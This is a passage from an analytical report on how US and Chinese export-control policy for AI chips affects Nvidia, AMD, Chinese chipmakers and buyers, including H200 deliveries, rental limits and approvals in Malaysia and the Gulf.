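To keep selling to China under the January rule, AMD would have to continue making the MI325X after its other customers had moved to later chips. AMD also sells far fewer AI chips in the United States than Nvidia does, so the 50 percent cap would probably keep its licensed volume small even if BIS approved every application. A small and temporary market would give AMD little reason to keep an old chip in production, and even less to design a new one.

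### What investors hear about future products

In its annual report published after the H20 charge, Nvidia warns that export controls "increase the risk of investing in U.S. advanced semiconductor products" because a product may face new restrictions by the time it is ready to sell. Nvidia gives the H20 as the example. The company also says it might be unable to develop replacements that need no license, and that it could lose business opportunities before officials decide on a license application.

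The report also describes harm from proposed rules. After members of Congress proposed mandatory features in exported chips, such as location tracking, Chinese officials publicly questioned whether the H20 contained built-in vulnerabilities. Nvidia denied it, but says the episode discouraged customers. Since the proposal had not become law, this loss came from the possibility of a restriction and from Beijing's use of that possibility.

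Nvidia also warns that customers outside China may redesign their products without American chips to avoid having to comply with the rules, and says that the mere possibility of more controls has reduced demand. This warning is harder to confirm. Some customers may have switched, but Nvidia's revenue doubled in a year while it left China out of its forecasts, so any such loss is small compared with the growth in demand.

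AMD has also warned investors that BIS could impose new license requirements on its products. Lawyers write these warnings partly to protect a company from lawsuits if its shares fall, so they have little reason to leave out a risk that may never materialize. The write-offs and forecasts are better evidence because they changed the numbers investors use to judge the companies.

### Lobbying to keep the decision open

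Nvidia and AMD tried to keep the AI OVERWATCH Act out of the defense bill. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) cites a *Politico* report from September 29, 2026 that the companies had stepped up their contacts with the White House and senior Commerce Department officials. They wanted the administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the act, and they proposed changes to another bill, the Chip Security Act. They argued that broad restrictions would speed up the development of China's chip industry and cut American companies off from a large market.

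A week before the *Politico* report, Huang and Su attended a state dinner for Xi Jinping. Before Xi's visit, Senator Warren had written to President Trump asking him to confirm that Huang would not take part in the negotiations. Congressional leaders agreed to include the act despite the lobbying, but the companies may have won changes to its terms.

Companies harmed by unpredictable rules still have reason to fight a law that would settle the matter for 18 months, because the law would settle it with a refusal. In the worked example, a company should prefer the uncertainty, since it expects $500 million if it waits for an uncertain decision and gets nothing from China if it knows BIS will refuse.

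Chipmakers seem to want predictable permission or, failing that, an administration they can persuade. In its annual report, Nvidia objects to the GAIN AI Act, an earlier proposal, partly because it would restrict the Trump administration's ability to adapt the existing rules. But that flexibility also allowed the government to stop H20 sales without warning in April 2025.

### Sales and investment at Chinese rivals

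Huawei and its rival Cambricon stand to lose if the United States approves exports of Nvidia's chips to China. If Nvidia might return to the market with a better chip, a Chinese chipmaker that builds more capacity risks being unable to sell what it makes. Uncertainty about American policy should therefore discourage some Chinese investment, while a certain and lasting ban should encourage it. Nvidia's warning that controls increase investment in its foreign competitors mostly describes an effect of the restriction itself, rather than of uncertainty about it.

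Cambricon is the easier company to check because it publishes quarterly results.

| Quarter | Cambricon's revenue (billion yuan) | American policy on the H20 |
|---|---|---|
| July to September 2024 | 0.12 | No license needed |
| October to December 2024 | 0.99 | No license needed |
| January to March 2025 | 1.11 | No license needed |
| April to June 2025 | 1.77 | License required from April 9; none granted |
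| July to September 2025 | 1.73 | Licenses announced in July, granted from August |

Losing access to Nvidia's H20 explains at most part of Cambricon's growth in China. Cambricon's revenue rose by 59 percent in the quarter when the H20 disappeared from the market and fell by 2 percent in the quarter when licenses returned, as one would expect if Chinese buyers switched to Cambricon whenever they lost access to Nvidia. But its largest increase by far, eightfold, came at the end of 2024, while Nvidia could still sell the H20 freely. Buyers also cannot switch to a new supplier, test its chips and receive them within a few weeks, so some of the sales in the spring of 2025 must have come from orders placed before the April notice.

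At the end of April 2025, Cambricon announced a plan to raise up to about 5 billion yuan from investors, mainly to develop chips and software for large AI models. The announcement came three weeks after the H20 notice, but the notice may not have prompted it. A share sale of that size usually takes longer to prepare, and Cambricon's own sales gave it enough reason to expand.

Huawei does not report its AI chip business separately. The whole company spent 161.5 billion yuan on research and development in 2022, 164.7 billion in 2023 and 179.7 billion in 2024. The share of revenue spent on research and development fell from 25 to 21 percent over this period, when Washington first imposed and then tightened its chip limits. These figures also cover phones, telecom networks and cars, so spending on AI chips could have increased greatly even though the overall share fell.

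Sales would be a poor measure of demand even if Huawei published them. Both companies depend on scarce factory capacity at SMIC, so they cannot quickly make more chips when American policy brings them more customers. Higher demand would first lead to longer waits and higher prices. The price of the Ascend 950DT has risen, but Huawei blamed component supply, so the increase may not reflect higher demand.

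Market share figures suggest that Beijing is doing more than Washington to reduce Nvidia's share of the Chinese AI chip market. Mills reports that the research firm Bernstein expected that share to fall from roughly 40 percent in 2025 to around 8 percent by the end of 2026, and Huawei's to reach about 50 percent. Washington loosened its limit over that period by allowing the H200, so if American restrictions were the main cause, Nvidia's share should have risen. These figures are forecasts, but Nvidia's decision to stop shipping makes the predicted decline more believable.

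The two governments' decisions overlapped for most of this period:

| Period | Washington | Beijing | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to July 2025 | Stopped H20 sales without warning | Had not yet begun its main effort against the H20 | Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion; Cambricon's revenue jumped |
| August 2025 to January 2026 | Licensed the H20 and MI308 | Discouraged purchases | Nvidia sold about $60 million of H20s; AMD sold $390 million of MI308s in one quarter |
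| February to October 2026 | Licensed the H200 | Restricted imports | Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper chips in the last three months |
| November 2026 | Left its H200 policy in place | Kept restricting imports | Nvidia stopped shipping |

Washington acted largely alone only in the spring of 2025, and that episode combined a restriction with a surprise. Nvidia's accounts make it possible to roughly separate the two, because the write-off measures the surprise and the lost sales measure the restriction. No comparable figures exist for Huawei or Cambricon. Detecting an effect of uncertainty on them would require knowing when they committed to new capacity and what they expected Washington to do at the time.

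Beijing's import restrictions may have removed much of the uncertainty that would otherwise hold Chinese chipmakers back. Huawei has less to fear from an American export approval if Chinese officials will keep the approved chips out. The restrictions hurt the Chinese companies that wanted to buy those chips.

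## How uncertainty about the next chip affects buyers

A chipmaker can wait for a license more easily than an AI developer can wait for chips. Nvidia used spare factory capacity for Rubin, but a Chinese company without enough computing power falls further behind every month. Uncertainty also gives buyers a reason to wait if a better chip might soon become available, but a reason to buy as many as they can now if the permitted chip might become unavailable.

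### Five ways to get computing power

A Chinese company that does not know whether the US government will approve the H200's successor for export has five main choices. Each has a different downside if American rules change.

| Choice | Cost if Washington approves the successor | Cost if Washington tightens its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s now | Owns slower chips than competitors that waited | Keeps the chips but may lose repairs and support |
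| Wait | Has lost the work it could have done in the meantime | May lose access to the H200 as well |
| Switch to Chinese chips | Has paid to adapt its software and must pay again to switch back | Little, if Chinese suppliers can deliver |
| Rent abroad | Little, if the contract is short | May lose access in the middle of a project |
| Buy smuggled chips | Has paid far more than the legal price | Pays even more for the next batch, with a greater risk that officials catch the seller |

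Suppose a company with a fixed budget is deciding whether to wait for the next chip, and counts only the work its chips will do over the next four years. If it buys H200s today, it gets four years of work from them. If it waits a year and Washington approves a successor with 1.7 times the computing power for the same money, it gets three years at the higher speed, equal to 5.1 years of H200 work. If Washington refuses, the company buys H200s a year late and gets three years of work.

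Waiting is worthwhile only if the chance of approval is above about 48 percent. If the company might also lose access to the H200 while it waits, leaving it with nothing, the chance has to be above 78 percent.

A longer delay makes waiting much less attractive. Even if approval were certain, the successor would have to offer more than twice the computing power for the money to justify a two-year wait, and more than four times as much to justify a three-year wait. President Trump's statement in November 2026 that China could have Blackwell in two or three years therefore gave Chinese companies little reason to hold off buying H200s. The calculation also understates the case for buying now, because a company can sell its old chips or use them to run finished models after a better chip arrives.

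### What Chinese companies ordered

Chinese companies mostly tried to buy early. The Information, a technology publication, reported that they ordered at least $16 billion of H20s in the first three months of 2025, just before the US government required a license. Nvidia sold only $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter when the requirement took effect. Fear of a ban probably explains only part of the rush, since DeepSeek's success that winter had also increased demand for chips to run its models.

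At the end of December 2025, Reuters reported that Chinese companies had ordered more than 2 million H200s for 2026, at about $27,000 each, while Nvidia had 700,000 in stock. The orders may overstate demand, because a buyer that expects to receive only part of its order has a reason to ask for more than it needs.

Buyers also worried about paying for chips that never arrived. Reuters reported in January 2026 that Nvidia wanted full payment in advance, with no right to cancel. Nvidia replied that it would never require customers to pay for products they did not receive. A buyer that orders early bears the risk that either government will block the delivery, unless it can cancel for free.

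### What they received

Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers by May 2026, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and the online retailer JD.com, but they also needed Beijing's permission. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, reviews each purchase separately, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. A company has to specify how many chips it wants and why, as The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026) reports.

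Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" of H200 chips had shipped to mainland China or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). By mid-August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000. By early November, several large internet companies had each received about that many, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). About 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong.

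The reported numbers shrink at each stage:

| Stage | Number of chips |
|---|---|
| H200s that Chinese companies ordered for 2026 | More than 2 million |
| Nvidia chips that Washington approved | Almost 580,000, possibly including H20s |
| H200s that Beijing might allow in total | Fewer than 200,000 |
| H200s that reached the large internet companies | About 10,000 each for several of them |

Even if all ten approved buyers had received 10,000 chips each, the total would be 100,000, which is half of Beijing's reported ceiling and about 17 percent of what Washington approved.

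Nvidia's sales figures fit that estimate. In the quarter to October 25, it sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China, which would be about 89,000 H200s at $27,000 each. The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would be worth about $16 billion at that price, so although the Chinese companies had lost time, Nvidia or its partners probably still owned most of the chips and had most of the money tied up in the delay.

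Beijing did offer them a partial alternative. Washington's licenses reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000 chips, and Chinese regulators wanted most of these kept off the mainland, with Hong Kong as the suggested location. Tom's Hardware points out that Hong Kong lacks the electricity to run them. An H200 draws up to 700 watts, so 600,000 would need about 420 megawatts before counting cooling or the rest of each server.

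### Was Beijing holding out for Blackwell?

One explanation for Beijing's limits is that it was refusing older chips to get better ones. The timing in 2025 lends this some support. Chinese officials were discouraging H20 purchases in August, the same month Trump said he might sell China a weakened Blackwell. In December, Trump offered the much more powerful H200. Chinese purchases of licensed Nvidia chips then rose sharply in 2026.

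Beijing rationed the H200 tightly and by purpose, which it would not have done if it wanted only a better chip. The Information reported that Beijing would allow H200s for training models and wanted companies to favor Chinese processors for running them. This division fits the strengths of the two countries' chips, since Chinese alternatives cannot yet match the H200 for training, and the H200's software widens the gap. In *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026), analysts describe the July decision as a way to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while China continued to pursue self-sufficiency.

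Beijing has also turned away chips regardless of their generation. In late 2025 it banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers. That September, the *Financial Times* reported that China's internet regulator had told companies to stop ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a workstation card that Nvidia made for China using its Blackwell design. The Blackwell design was evidently not enough to satisfy Beijing, but the card was much weaker than a Blackwell data-center chip, so refusing it does not prove that Beijing would refuse a B300.

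Beijing's wish to protect Chinese chipmakers explains more of this record than its hope of getting Blackwell does. But Beijing could ration the H200 to help Huawei and still hope for a better offer. China has also cited cybersecurity, which could justify limits on any American chip.

One large order fits less well with the explanation that Beijing is protecting Chinese chipmakers. Reuters reported in October 2026 that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 cards, which comply with American export rules, at a combined list price above $35 billion. These cards would compete directly with Chinese chips used to run models. If Beijing lets them all in, it is protecting its chipmakers less than its H200 policy suggests. But they may not all be delivered, since H200 deliveries fell far short of orders.

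### The price of going around both governments

Chinese companies that could not legally get enough chips pushed up prices in the unofficial market, so a company that had waited for a better chip and then needed H200s in a hurry paid much more than if it had bought them earlier. By the end of October 2026, a seller in mainland China was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At Nvidia's reported price, the eight chips alone would have cost about $216,000.

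Servers with Blackwell chips cost more than 20 million yuan. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) gives a black-market price of $2.8 million for a B300 "rack". Because the two prices are so close, both probably refer to a server with eight chips.

If so, buyers were paying nearly the same for computing power in either generation. The H200 server cost about 47 yuan per unit of TPP and the B300 server about 46, though the B300 server cost almost 50% more for the same speed at 16 bits. These are asking prices from very few sources, so the match may be partly coincidence. Still, it suggests that sellers were charging for performance and that buyers cared little whether Washington had approved the chip's generation.

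Buyers of smuggled Blackwell chips also risk overpaying. If Washington licensed Blackwell and Beijing let it in, a company that had just paid $2.8 million for a smuggled server would see competitors buy the same server for far less. Prosecution is a more immediate danger for the people who supply the chips. In 2026, American prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers into China.

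### Renting abroad

Many Chinese developers avoided import problems by renting chips in other countries, where they could use Blackwell and Beijing's import limits did not apply. But the cloud company they rented from could lose its own supply. ABC News reports that in June 2025 Nvidia put Megaspeed, the Singapore company suspected of diverting chips to China, on a "no sell" list. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Nvidia and Megaspeed, so Megaspeed's Chinese customers had been relying on a very large supplier.

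Nvidia restricted this route before BIS did. On November 3, 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia had told cloud companies to sell at least 51 percent of their services to non-Chinese customers. Stan (2026), in *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports*, adds that the demand applied only to new contracts and that Nvidia's sales staff made it verbally. Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the demand. Udinmwen (2026), in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits*, describes the 51 percent as a share of revenue and includes the comment "It will definitely hurt business". If the share is measured by revenue, Chinese customers who pay higher prices reach the 49 percent cap with fewer chips.

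BIS's limit, set two weeks later, is far stricter for a large data center. A company with 10,000 B300s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers under Nvidia's terms, but would need a BIS license to rent them more than 222. Nvidia's terms also did not apply to existing contracts, while BIS gave existing data centers until February 17, 2027, to comply. A Chinese developer that signed a long contract in October to avoid Nvidia's new terms could therefore lose most of its rented computing power within months.

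### Singapore and Malaysia

Bankers estimated that about half of all financing deals for upcoming Malaysian data centers had stopped before BIS had changed any rule, Teoh (2026) reported in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* on November 13, three days before the announcement. This is some of the clearest evidence that expected rules can delay investment, but an investigation into smuggling was alarming lenders at the same time, so the effect of the expected rules can't be isolated.

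Malaysia had a lot to lose. It attracted 123.5 billion ringgit of data center and cloud investment in the first nine months of 2026 (Mustaffa, *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’*, 2026), and some projects depended on demand from Chinese AI companies. After the rule came out, Trade Minister Johari Abdul Ghani said operators should comply (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026), but the government did not yet know exactly what compliance required. It asked Washington to explain the licensing process and how the rule treats services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). It planned to notify 117 approved projects once it had an answer (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

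By November 24, Malaysia was preparing to warn data centre operators about companies on American blacklists. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) mentions a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix had run Nvidia chips for Alibaba in the state of Johor. An operator can rent space to one company without knowing who ultimately uses the chips, but under the new rule that user could determine whether the operator gets its next shipment.

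Then the shipments stopped. Nvidia told its manufacturing partners not to send servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, according to a *Financial Times* report carried in The Straits Times' *Nvidia halts server shipments to four South-east Asian countries, including Singapore* (2026) on November 26. Dell and Supermicro passed the news on to buyers. It was unclear whether the halt would last only until the companies had worked out how to comply. (Nvidia's board had reinstated Jensen Huang as chief executive three days earlier.)

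The halt affected buyers in Singapore whether or not they served Chinese customers. Singapore's government had already confirmed that it was looking into Megaspeed over possible false declarations about servers sent through the country to Malaysia. Operators in Singapore may now need a separate license for each generation. This is a serious problem for data center owners, who expect to use a building through several generations of chips and must design its power and cooling before knowing which ones they can import.

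### The Gulf approvals

Buyers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia have had better terms than those in China, but their permission has also mostly been for one generation. In November 2025, the Commerce Department authorized G42 in the Emirates and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s. The GB300 is a Blackwell product that combines B300 chips with Nvidia's own processor. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

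The announcement names Blackwell but not Rubin. The word "equivalent" might let buyers substitute some faster chips, each using up more of the total. At a TPP of 60,000 per chip in a liquid-cooled rack, 35,000 Blackwell chips have a total TPP of 2.1 billion, the same as 15,000 Rubins. But a license covers only the items in the application, and these licenses are confidential. The safer reading is that G42 and Humain can choose among the chips they described to BIS and would need a new license for Rubin unless they had already listed it.

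Microsoft's experience in the Emirates supports that reading. The company said in November 2025 that its newest licenses allowed it to ship GB300s there equivalent to 60,400 A100s. Officials had measured a 2025 chip in units of a 2020 one, but Microsoft still had to get new licenses to add the GB300s to the older chips it had already shipped. However, BIS can approve a successor in advance, as it did for Cerebras.

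In May 2025, press reports described a preliminary political agreement that would let the Emirates import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year until at least 2027. Read literally, "most advanced" would include Rubin once it went on sale. But the agreement was a plan for issuing licenses, and exporters would still need the licenses themselves before shipping any chips.

Whether export permission carries over to the next chip matters far more to these buyers than the first license. The Emirates and the United States have announced a data center campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of 5 gigawatts. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's 35,000 GB300s would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4 percent of that capacity. American companies are supposed to operate much of the site, but most of its chips will need later licenses and will probably be from later generations. Humain has announced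 plans for up to 600,000 Nvidia chips over three years, some of them in the United States.

G42 and Humain are building in the expectation that the US government will keep approving chip exports to them. They have better reason to expect this than Chinese buyers do, because their approvals covered Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation on sale at the time.

### Which government buyers respond to

In 2026, Chinese policy affected H200 purchases more than uncertainty about American policy did. Washington approved several times as many of the chips as reached the mainland. Chinese companies left 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong because they lacked Beijing's permission, not because they had lost interest or decided to wait for Blackwell. The same companies were still paying three times the previous year's price for the few H200s on the unofficial market.

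Washington's decisions matter more than Beijing's in other cases. Its refusal to license Blackwell keeps that generation out of China's legal market, and its new rule is closing the rental route. In Malaysia and the Gulf, Beijing has no say over imports. Most of this influence comes from American restrictions that buyers can already see, but the Malaysian financing freeze is the best example of buyers reacting to a rule that did not yet exist.

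Dated orders and cancellations would show how much buyers respond to uncertainty about the next chip better than total sales would, because blocked deliveries and decisions to wait both reduce total sales. If Chinese companies were waiting for Blackwell, their orders for older chips should have fallen after Trump said in August 2025 that he might allow its sale, and recovered after his press secretary ruled that out in November. But Beijing was discouraging H20 purchases throughout that period, so even monthly orders would need a comparison group, such as Chinese companies' purchases for data centers abroad.

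Unofficial prices offer another test of buyers' expectations, because these sales need neither government's approval. News that Blackwell might become legal should lower the price of a smuggled Blackwell server and, to a lesser extent, an H200 server. Comparing weekly prices before and after Trump's November 2026 remark would show whether buyers believed him.
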